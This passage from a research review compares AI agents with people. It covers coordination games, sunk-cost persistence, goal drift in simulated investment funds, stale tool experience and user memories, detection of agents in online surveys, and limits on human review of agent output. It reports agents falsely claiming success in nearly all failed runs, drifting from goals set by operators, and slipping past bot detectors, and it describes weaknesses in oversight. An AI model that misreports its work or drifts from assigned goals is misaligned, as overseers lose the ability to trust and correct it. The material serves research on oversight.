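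The evidence for this is thin. The correlation combines three machines with different odds, so ratings that rose on a bad machine and fell on a better one could cancel out. A player who judged the risk correctly early on would also have no reason to change the rating. GPT-4.1's fairness ratings did differ somewhat between machines, averaging 60 for one that paid out half the time and 54 for one that paid out 35% of the time. The ratings are also one model's reports about itself, which may not match how it plays. In the gambling experiments by Horowitz and Plonsky, models' choices followed the latest results very closely.

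### Models that switch more than people

In some tasks, models change course far more than people do. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared groups of people with groups of models in a number game. Each player picks a number, and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much. A game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds.

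Suppose three players choose 15, 20 and 25, and the target is 80. They learn that the total is 20 too low. If each of them adds 20, the new total is 120, which is 40 too high. The group does better if one player makes the correction and the others keep their numbers.

Groups of people moved towards this kind of arrangement. As they got closer to the target, fewer players changed their numbers, especially in larger groups. In games where players learned the size of the error, the share of people who never changed their number was 4% in groups of two or three and 19% in groups of ten or more. No model kept the same number throughout. At the start, it was common for all or nearly all of the models in a group to change their numbers from one round to the next, and models kept changing their numbers much more often than people did until the end.

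Models also made larger corrections. If a group's total was 20 too low, people together added about 15 on average, which would leave the total about 5 too low. Models added about 28, which would leave it about 8 too high. Both groups would get closer to the target, but the models would tend to overshoot it and come back. Copies of one model often chose similar or identical numbers, which makes overshooting more likely because the players all correct the same error at once.

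Constant switching didn't always hurt the models. In small groups that learned only "too high" or "too low", people took 9.3 rounds on average (counting unsolved games as 15), while the models took between 6.7 and 9.0. People had the clearest advantage in small groups that knew the size of the error, where they took 4.3 rounds and the models took between 5.0 and 11.3.

To change this behaviour, Maini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often. The model almost never kept its number before training and nearly always did by the end. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, since a group can't correct an error if every member keeps its number.

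The main results come from older models (DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3), and the human data come from an experiment published in 2011. Newer models may switch less. But telling the models to develop a consistent role and to react less when others overreacted didn't reliably help, and neither did changing the temperature.

### What favours repetition or switching

Agents' tendencies to repeat and to switch are less contradictory than they seem, partly because the studies count different things. In the number game, going from 25 to 26 counts as a switch. In Ye's test, an agent that tries four different tools from the same broken group still counts as repeating itself. MiMo did this at the change to C.

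The feedback differs too. In the number game, a correct total ends the game, so players choose another number only after a failure, and "too low" suggests what to do next. In Ye's test, the agent has a long record of successful calls before the tools change, and the failure message doesn't point to an alternative. Past success could also explain why GPT-5 repeated a recipe that worked in the potion game. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to one potion even though its attempts nearly always failed, so success can't be the only cause of repetition.

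An agent is also more likely to stick with an earlier routine if it can appear to finish the job that way. DeepSeek could draft an invitation after every calendar tool had failed, and a research agent can always open another page. In the number game, however, a player who sticks with the old routine gets a wrong total.

Finally, frequent change can itself be a pattern in the context. After five rounds with five different numbers, a sixth number fits the pattern better than a repeat. This could explain some of the switching, although Maini and colleagues didn't test it. One test would be to give a model a history in which it had kept the same number and see whether it continued to.

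In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its number in response to feedback within a game, but listed 25 as its opening number in each of the first nine games. Before the tenth, it calculated that about 38 would be half the average target for two players. It then chose 25 again "for consistency".

These results don't support "rigorous pattern consistency" as a general description of agents. GPT-5.5 kept varying the tools it called, and models in the number game rarely kept the same number. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept to a rigid pattern in many runs, but it sometimes continued after the pattern had stopped being useful, which is the weakness that HABD attributes to people. It also settled on different groups in different runs, so its consistency within a session didn't make it predictable across sessions.

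HABD's idea that agents refine their behaviour through an objective function describes training better than it describes a session. In the IBIS and number-game experiments, the trained models changed in the direction that the researchers rewarded. During a session, an agent can adapt only through its context, and whether it does depends on the model, the feedback and the instructions. The claim that people are more prone to inertia remains largely untested, because neither Ye's test nor IBIS measured people's performance. The number game did include people, who were more likely than the models to keep doing the same thing, which often helped the group.

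## How earlier goals and stored experience persist

An agent that sticks with an old tool or a bad search usually does limited harm. It can do more harm if it keeps working towards a goal its supervisor has changed, or relies on notes that have gone out of date since it saved them months ago. HABD would predict this kind of persistence in people but not in agents.

### Keeping to a goal for too long

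People often persist with a goal they would do better to abandon, which psychologists call the *sunk cost fallacy*. Molinaro and colleagues compared people and models on this tendency, using a fishing game that other researchers had designed for people. Players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and score a point for each full net. Each round offers a different quantity of each animal, and the player chooses one kind to take. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches from crabs to fish loses the crabs already in the net.

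Suppose a net can hold 33 units and already contains 10 units of crab. If each round now offers 2 units of crab or 8 of fish, filling the net with crab will take another 12 rounds, while starting again with fish will take 5, so the player should throw away the crab. The offers change gradually and sometimes jump, so choices like this come up repeatedly over the 300 rounds.

The main measure is the *indifference point*, which is how much better switching has to be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of 0. Players with a positive indifference point persist too long, and those with a negative one give up too early.

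| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 32B | GPT-5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference point | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 4.55 | −1.68 |
| Nets filled | 38.6 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Chose the best alternative when switching | 95% | 97% | 90% | 94% | 82% |

Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never switched. It abandoned a goal once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, so its indifference point is theoretically infinite and it has no column. The order of the options changed every round, so it wasn't taking the first one listed, as it seemed to do in the potion game. Centaur, the model trained to imitate people, was the only one that switched too readily.

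Models that persisted about as much as people didn't always play like them. Qwen filled fewer nets than people did, possibly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but the data from the original experiment were public, so it may have learned from them in training. The indifference point also varied much less across Gemini's runs than across people, with a standard deviation of 0.53 for Gemini and 1.63 for people.

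*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* attributes people's persistence to attention. While people pursue one goal, they become less sensitive to information about the others, especially when they are close to reaching it. Models receive all three offers in writing every round, but they may not give each one equal weight.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

Players in the fishing game choose their own goals, but a working agent usually gets its goal from the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator puts at the start of its context. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from that goal.

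Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The profitable stocks were never the clean ones, so they could tell from the agent's trades which goal it was following.

In one version, news reports and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to change. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund reached that size. This temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers scored the agent over the next 10.

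They scored what the agent bought separately from what it failed to sell:

drift through action = φ_baseline − φ_test
drift through inaction = ψ_test − ψ_baseline

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio that still fits the temporary goal. The baseline comes from runs with no pressure and no temporary goal. Negative scores count as zero. If an agent invests 80% of its money according to its assigned goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2.

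All four models drifted to some extent. When the system prompt simply stated the profit goal, pressure towards lower emissions produced scores between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift. After being given a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially in as few as 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

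Drift increased as the temporary phase got longer. This could have happened because the original instruction was further back in the context, or because the context held more examples of the agent pursuing the temporary goal. To test length alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores were then much lower.

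In a second test, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies, tool calls and results with random characters. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies. The researchers conclude that imitation of earlier behaviour matters more than length, although they call the evidence from this test only suggestive. An agent that copied the random characters would stop trading, and the scoring counts unspent money as drift. The test therefore shows that agents can imitate even nonsense in their record, but not that they adopt the goal behind earlier actions.

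### Changing the goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Pressure alone now had almost no effect over 30 steps on any model except GPT-4o mini, which they had included for comparison.

The researchers then reversed the goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for the lowest emissions. The agent continued for another 10 steps, during which it received news and emails that favoured profit. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to take up the new goal. Sonnet usually succeeded when it could reason at length first, and the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched immediately.

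In one failed run, Sonnet ranked its stocks by growth and put the whole quarter's budget into two oil companies. In a successful run, the reasoning version wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

The agent had in fact been following its instructions. The researchers had replaced the old instruction without telling the agent, so its context contained only the new goal and a record that contradicted it. An employee in this position would remember the old instruction and realise that someone had changed it. The agents that failed were continuing the behaviour that the old instruction had produced, even though that instruction was no longer in their context.

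An explicit announcement might have helped Sonnet, because in a separate test its standard version usually followed a user's message over a conflicting system prompt. Qwen followed the system prompt more often in that test, yet it ignored a rewritten system prompt after 15 steps of profit-seeking. A short test of whose instructions an agent follows is therefore a poor guide to whether it will drift.

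### Taking over another agent's work

A company may replace the model behind an agent halfway through a job, and the new model then continues a record it didn't create. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from profit towards lower emissions. Newer models then took over for 10 steps.

All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run. Qwen3 235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, continued in the direction GPT-4o mini had taken. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised that their goal was profit but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. A different run might have influenced the models more or less.

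The models did even worse when they took over a record that included a planned change of goal after 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the clean stocks they had inherited.

Some models did this with their own portfolios too. One Qwen agent noted that profit was now its only objective and called two of its stocks "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". This resembles the omission bias models showed in moral dilemmas.

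Menon and colleagues suspected that some agents were unsure whether the "budget" included earlier investments, so they added a sentence to the system prompt saying that it did. GPT-5 mini, which had partly followed its goal, then followed it consistently. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Clearer instructions help when an agent has misunderstood its goal, but most of these models strayed from theirs for some other reason.

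Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, where agents managed a hospital queue and had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill the patients were. Most models returned to this goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier to get right than managing a portfolio.

### Experience with a tool that has changed

An agent's knowledge of how to do a job can also go out of date. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar takes participants' names in a field labelled "attendees", and the other in "guests". If an agent uses the wrong field, the calendar accepts the request but saves the meeting with no participants.

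Six models did tasks such as scheduling a meeting. Some agents were new to the service, while others had just completed a similar task on the same version of it or the other version. All could search the current documentation and look at what the service had saved. The table shows the share of tasks they completed correctly.

| | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
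| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The incomplete documentation might say that priorities run from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. The experienced agents had learned this from the user's earlier request, and a person would probably have trusted that too. The failures with complete documentation are harder to excuse. Even when the tool's definition listed the current fields, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 49% of the time. One agent noticed that a field was no longer in the definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

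Experience made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every new agent looked them up before its first attempt, but at most 6% of experienced agents consulted it. When the documentation was complete, agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs. The success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Telling agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction came with the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt, because agents followed the instruction on the earlier task and then ignored it on the later one. Reading also didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling agents to check the saved result and correct any mistakes worked more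 generally, with 91% success with complete documentation and 69% without, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

The services were small and artificial, and Xu and colleagues chose changes that produced no error message. The results show how badly agents can handle such changes, but they don't measure how often agents will encounter them.

### Chess experts and the familiar solution

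Experience can hold people back in a similar way. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The "smothered mate", a trick that young players learn early, took five moves. A less familiar mate took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, but only three of six international masters, two of eleven masters and none of eleven candidate masters did. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the familiar smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it. The availability of the familiar mate had lowered these players' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker.

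The players who missed the shorter mate did look for it, typically for eight or nine seconds. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports eye-tracking evidence that experts keep looking at information that fits their first idea, even when they believe they are searching for alternatives, which may explain why the search failed. The candidate masters may also have stopped too soon, since they took two minutes on average to find the shorter mate when it was the only one. They already had a winning solution and, like Simon's satisficing buyer, settled for it.

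The agents that Xu and colleagues tested also stopped looking once they had a method that had worked. But the agents' outdated requests failed, whereas a smothered mate still wins the game. When Sheridan and Reingold (2013) made the familiar move a blunder in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, every expert avoided it. Chess players can work out the consequences of a bad move from the board, but the agents saw only that the service had accepted their request. Agents that checked the saved result after making an outdated request nearly always corrected the mistake (94 of 97 runs).

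Greater expertise protected the chess players, while more practice hurt the agents, but the comparison isn't fair because a grandmaster knows a huge variety of positions and the agents had only repeated one kind of task. A closer human parallel is a 1989 study, described by Bilalić and colleagues, in which bridge players had to adapt to new rules. Deep rule changes gave experts more trouble than novices. The experts still played better than the novices, whereas agents with out-of-date experience did worse than agents with none.

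### Outdated memories about a user

Facts about people can go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that remembers both should stop suggesting cycling.

The researchers created 400 cases like this and placed them in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half the cases, the new information concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it undermined a related fact, as the broken leg does. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, with CUPMEM, their memory system built around the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

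| Type of request | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, related fact | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly ("Does the user still cycle?") | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Wrongly assumes the old fact ("Since the user cycles every day...") | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Depends on the new fact ("Suggest a commute plan") | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it, but complied with most requests that assumed the fact was still true. It scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

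CUPMEM reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on requests like the commute plan, which most resemble everyday use.

No people took the test, and some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland. But the user could be on holiday, and a good human assistant might ask which is true.

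### What clearing, editing and retraining remove

Clearing an agent's context seems to remove the main source of inherited drift, since the models that copied GPT-4o mini's drift didn't drift without its record. But it doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, so an agent managing a fund would still own the stocks it had bought for its old goal.

Showing an agent less of its history may not be enough to change its goals. When Molinaro and colleagues let models see only the last 12 trials of the potion game, most became less accurate, but the goals they chose hardly changed.

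Clearing the context also throws away useful experience. With incomplete documentation, the experienced agents succeeded 100% of the time if the tool was unchanged and 23% if it had changed, compared with 63% for new agents. If q is the probability that the tool has changed, experience is worth keeping as long as

1 − 0.77q > 0.63

or q is below about 48%. Most tools change far less often than that between one task and the next, so wiping an agent's experience after every task would usually do more harm than good.

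Xu and colleagues found that out-of-date experience lowered agents' success by 53 percentage points, compared with valid experience, when it stayed in the conversation. The loss was still 27 points when agents saved their experience in a memory file and started a new session.

Editing the memory can remove an outdated note and keep the rest, but someone or something has to find the note first. LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. When new information arrived, it often retrieved the relevant old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of these entries for an update.

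Deleting an outdated memory can also remove information that may be needed later. The user's leg will heal, and she may want to cycle again. *PACMI* (2026) therefore proposes keeping outdated memories as historical records and tracing which other memories depended on them. Its test cases each contain six earlier memories, far fewer than an assistant would collect in a year.

Retraining can change a model's own habits, such as the expectation, presumably learned in training, that January is month 1. When the documentation didn't explain how months were numbered, new agents succeeded every time if January was month 1, but only 40% of the time if it was month 0. Retraining might also make models less likely to copy their own record, as it did for judgments of search results, but neither study of goal drift tried it. Retraining would not correct a wrong note in a memory file.

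Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, so it is an open question whether goals a model acquires in training drift in the same way.

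## Telling agents from people by their behaviour

A supervisor usually knows which workers are agents, but a shop or a polling company often can't tell. Many rules assume that only people are acting. A limit of two concert tickets per customer works only if each customer is one person, and a pollster counts each completed questionnaire as one person's opinion. After a cyberattack, investigators look for habits that might help them identify the attacker, but an attacker can mislead them by using agents. Zhang and colleagues proposed HABD partly to deal with problems like these.

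People are poor at telling agents from other people. In the experiment described in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants correctly identified 30.8% of their AI teammates, but also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI.

HABD proposes an automatic alternative. Software first records people and agents doing the same standard tasks. A model then learns how the two groups differ, either from labelled examples or, if there are too few, from a written list of known differences. It turns these differences into rules, applies them to new records, and writes a report on who probably acted and why. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often this method is right, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

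### Possible signals

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found that agents that pressed individual keys averaged less than 10 milliseconds between presses, while people were much slower and more irregular. This supports HABD's claim that human timing varies more. Slower measures, such as response times, are less reliable. Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, had suggested that response times in one of their datasets pointed to bots, but conceded after a critique that such patterns can't establish this.

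Pointer movement can also reveal an agent. In the FP-Agent experiment, the agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, whereas people's moved across the page. But *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that moved the pointer between clicks and typed one character at a time. One agent in the FP-Agent study also changed how it filled in text when the task asked for typing.

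These signals often come from the harness, so they can disappear when a developer updates it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to use an agent's clicks and timing to identify which of 14 models was driving it. Within one harness, they identified the most recognisable model with an F1 score of 96%. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both recovered much of the accuracy.

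Agents and people go through most jobs in a similar order, so the order of the main steps does little to tell them apart. Smaller steps differ more, but they also depend on the page and the instructions. Agents' preference for writing programs might stand out in a company's own logs, but a website's operator may see only the finished file, and human programmers work this way too.

Uniformity across accounts may remain a useful sign of agents for longer, since copies of one model tend to make similar choices. If a hundred new accounts all make the same unusual choice, that is better evidence of agents than anything one account does. However, it doesn't show that one operator controls the accounts, because a hundred unrelated customers may be using the same shopping assistant.

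### Two tests of detection

FP-Agent compared agents and people on a purpose-built website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven agent products made about 1,000 visits each, and 56 students provided 546 sessions. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements sorted the visits into eight classes, one for people and one for each agent, with an F1 score of 0.999.

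When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. This better indicates how it would perform on an unfamiliar website, but doesn't show how many people it would wrongly flag, because confusing one agent with another also lowers the score. Adding details of the browser and computer raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of that gain may come from recognising the researchers' computers, since the students used their own.

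Older bot detectors can mistake AI agents for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots, and three of them misclassified 30% to 39% of an agent's sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors recognised the agent essentially every time. But the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agent did ordinary tasks such as filling in forms, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart.

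In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had 97 people and three models (50 runs each) do the same 30 short psychological tasks in a browser. On 13 tasks, the results of people and agents didn't differ significantly. On a CAPTCHA, for example, they did equally well but clicked the pictures in different orders.

The researchers trained a classifier for each task and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers given only the participants' results averaged 0.55, while those given data on how the participants worked averaged 0.88.

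An AUC of 0.88 isn't enough to act on. If the scores of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of people catches only about 35% of agents. Combining results from several tasks should separate the two groups better.

The classifiers' accuracy also depends on which models they were trained on. In a separate test on three tasks, a classifier labelled Centaur, a model trained to imitate people's choices, as a person in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in tests like these.

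### When most of those flagged are people

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags. Suppose 1% of a website's visitors are agents, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of people. Out of 10,000 visitors, 100 are agents and 9,900 are people. The detector flags 95 agents and 198 people, so only 95 of the 293 flagged visitors, or about 32%, are agents.

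In general, if p is the share of visitors who are agents, d the share of agents the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged visitor is an agent is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 20% of visitors were agents, a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would be right about 92% of the visitors it flags. If only 1% were agents, the site could reach 91% by cutting wrongful flags to 0.1% of people. Catching the remaining 5% of agents would hardly help.

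A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 agents and four people flagged. But both detectors may well mistake the same people for agents.

### Agents in online surveys

Researchers have looked for agents in paid online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave coherent, human-seeming answers. According to *Who Answered This Survey?*, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that careful answers are no longer a reasonable sign of good data.

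Westwood showed what an agent can do, but did not show that many are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that sending an agent to a single survey is much easier than having it operate unaided on a survey platform. There it would need a credible account history and would have to pass identity and device checks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

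Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how common agents might be in online surveys. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several agents, then kept five that caught many agents but few people. The five included a commercial bot check and tests for unnatural typing, knowledge that people rarely have, and obedience to instructions in transparent text. All the commercial agents given general instructions failed at least one test, as did 2.4% of the people.

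The researchers then surveyed 76 to 205 participants on each of seven platforms. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes that the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people online, as they did in person.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | Share of failures who would be people |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 39% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 26% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 20% |
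| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 18% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 15% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 10% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 4% |

The true share of people is probably higher. Participants at home can look up answers or paste text, which people tested with a research assistant present were less likely to do. The researchers also chose the tests using the same 211 people, which tends to make the error rate look too low. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person, so these data can't show that Prolific had any agents.

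The tests could also miss some agents. An expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that was never caught. But it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so few people would use it to make money.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, found even fewer agents among 5,200 participants from 13 sources. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 of the sources and about 16% from the other, Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In an earlier trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool.

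The flagged responses in that study were mostly poor, while the chatbots the researchers ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, therefore suspects that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. If so, a survey company could remove every language-model agent and still have bad data, and any agents it missed could raise the measured quality.

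Including flagged responses can change a survey's results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33 with the flagged responses and 1.22 without them. This question was especially likely to show a difference, because people who use AI to answer surveys have a reason to approve of it.

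A person can also take the survey but get the answers from a chatbot. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Checking that a participant is a real person doesn't show whether they wrote the answers themselves.

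### People who look like agents

Survey participants who are wrongly flagged may lose their pay or their account. People wrongly flagged on other websites might be unable to book a flight or see a doctor online. On a site with a million visitors a day, the detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag 19,800 people daily.

These errors would probably affect some people more than others. If they came from the way someone uses a computer, the same people would be flagged every time, whereas random errors would flag everyone about once in 50 visits, which is annoying but bearable.

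People who use assistive technology are at particular risk of being mistaken for agents. Someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may click without moving a pointer, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. A screen reader reads the text in a page's code, so it may read instructions written in transparent text aloud to a blind participant, who could reasonably follow them. The typing test used by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues allows for autocomplete, which shows that designers can make exceptions. The FP-Agent study gives no separate results for users of assistive technology, and its human participants were all undergraduates.

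People can also be mistaken for bots because of their language. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes suspected bots that turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and took the survey for the money. They may have been breaking its rules, but a company that treated them as software would have misunderstood the problem.

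Designers can check whether a detector mistakes people for agents by testing it on people first. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues rejected. Without the in-person results, a researcher could have taken those failures as evidence of many agents.

Sometimes an agent is acting for a person. A blind customer might ask an agent to book a flight because the airline's website is hard to use with a screen reader. A detector that correctly identified and blocked the agent would also shut out the customer.

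### Agents that identify themselves

A website has less need to guess if agents declare what they are. The simplest declaration is a text label sent with each request, but anyone can copy a label. *Web Bot Auth*, an emerging standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs part of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. Cloudflare, which protects websites, runs a signed-agents scheme that works this way.

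A valid signature is strong evidence that the request came from whoever holds the key. The website can then give the agent its own rules, such as a limit on how fast it makes requests, or charge it for access. The website also doesn't need to study how its human visitors type. The signature identifies the agent's operator, but it doesn't show who gave the agent its instructions or whether the agent will behave well.

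The bigger weakness is that signing is voluntary. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list four of their seven agents as not taking part, and an operator that does take part can choose which requests to sign. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator didn't sign it. Websites that need to tell the two apart still have to use behavioural detection for those requests, despite its errors.

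Operators may also have little reason to identify their agents. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI, Manus was fully blocked, probably because it identifies itself, while the other six agents completed their tasks. If websites use declarations mainly to turn agents away, operators do better by not declaring their agents. Websites could give operators a reason to sign by letting declared agents in.

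## What the differences mean for human oversight

A supervisor who moves from managing clerks to managing agents will probably keep her old habits, which rest on assumptions that hold fairly well for people but less well for agents. With clerks, she can usually step in before a mistake spreads. She trusts people with good records, asks them what they would do in a difficult case, changes the rules by telling everyone, and has one clerk check another's work.

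### Time to step in

Suppose 20 agents each produce 2,000 words of records an hour, and one person has to check them. In a 2019 review of reading studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The share of the records she can read is

(238 × 60) / (20 × 2,000) = 14,280 / 40,000 = 36%

if she never stops to think about what she has read. Covering everything would take three people. Even 2,000 words would be a summary, since a model that writes 1,000 words in half a minute could fill 120,000 words in an hour.

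If a reviewer checks 36% of records at random and only one record contains a mistake, she has a 64% chance of missing it. If five records contain the same mistake, the chance that she misses all five is 0.64^5, or about 11%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a mistake that agents keep repeating, but a poor way to catch a single disastrous action.

One software company's use of AI pushed its code reviewers to their limit within a year. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to code, which a colleague normally reviews) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many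 pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer did no less work, commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout and approving about twice as many as before without comment. But the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total volume also grew, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

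This did not obviously hurt quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow one, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that is becoming harder to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully.

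They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, as well as for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go in without human review. Otherwise, which changes get reviewed will depend on how busy the reviewers are.

### Approving and interrupting

An agent can ask for permission before every action. At one action every 13 seconds, the pace of GPT-6 Astra on desktop tasks, one agent would make 277 requests an hour, and 20 agents would make more than 5,500.

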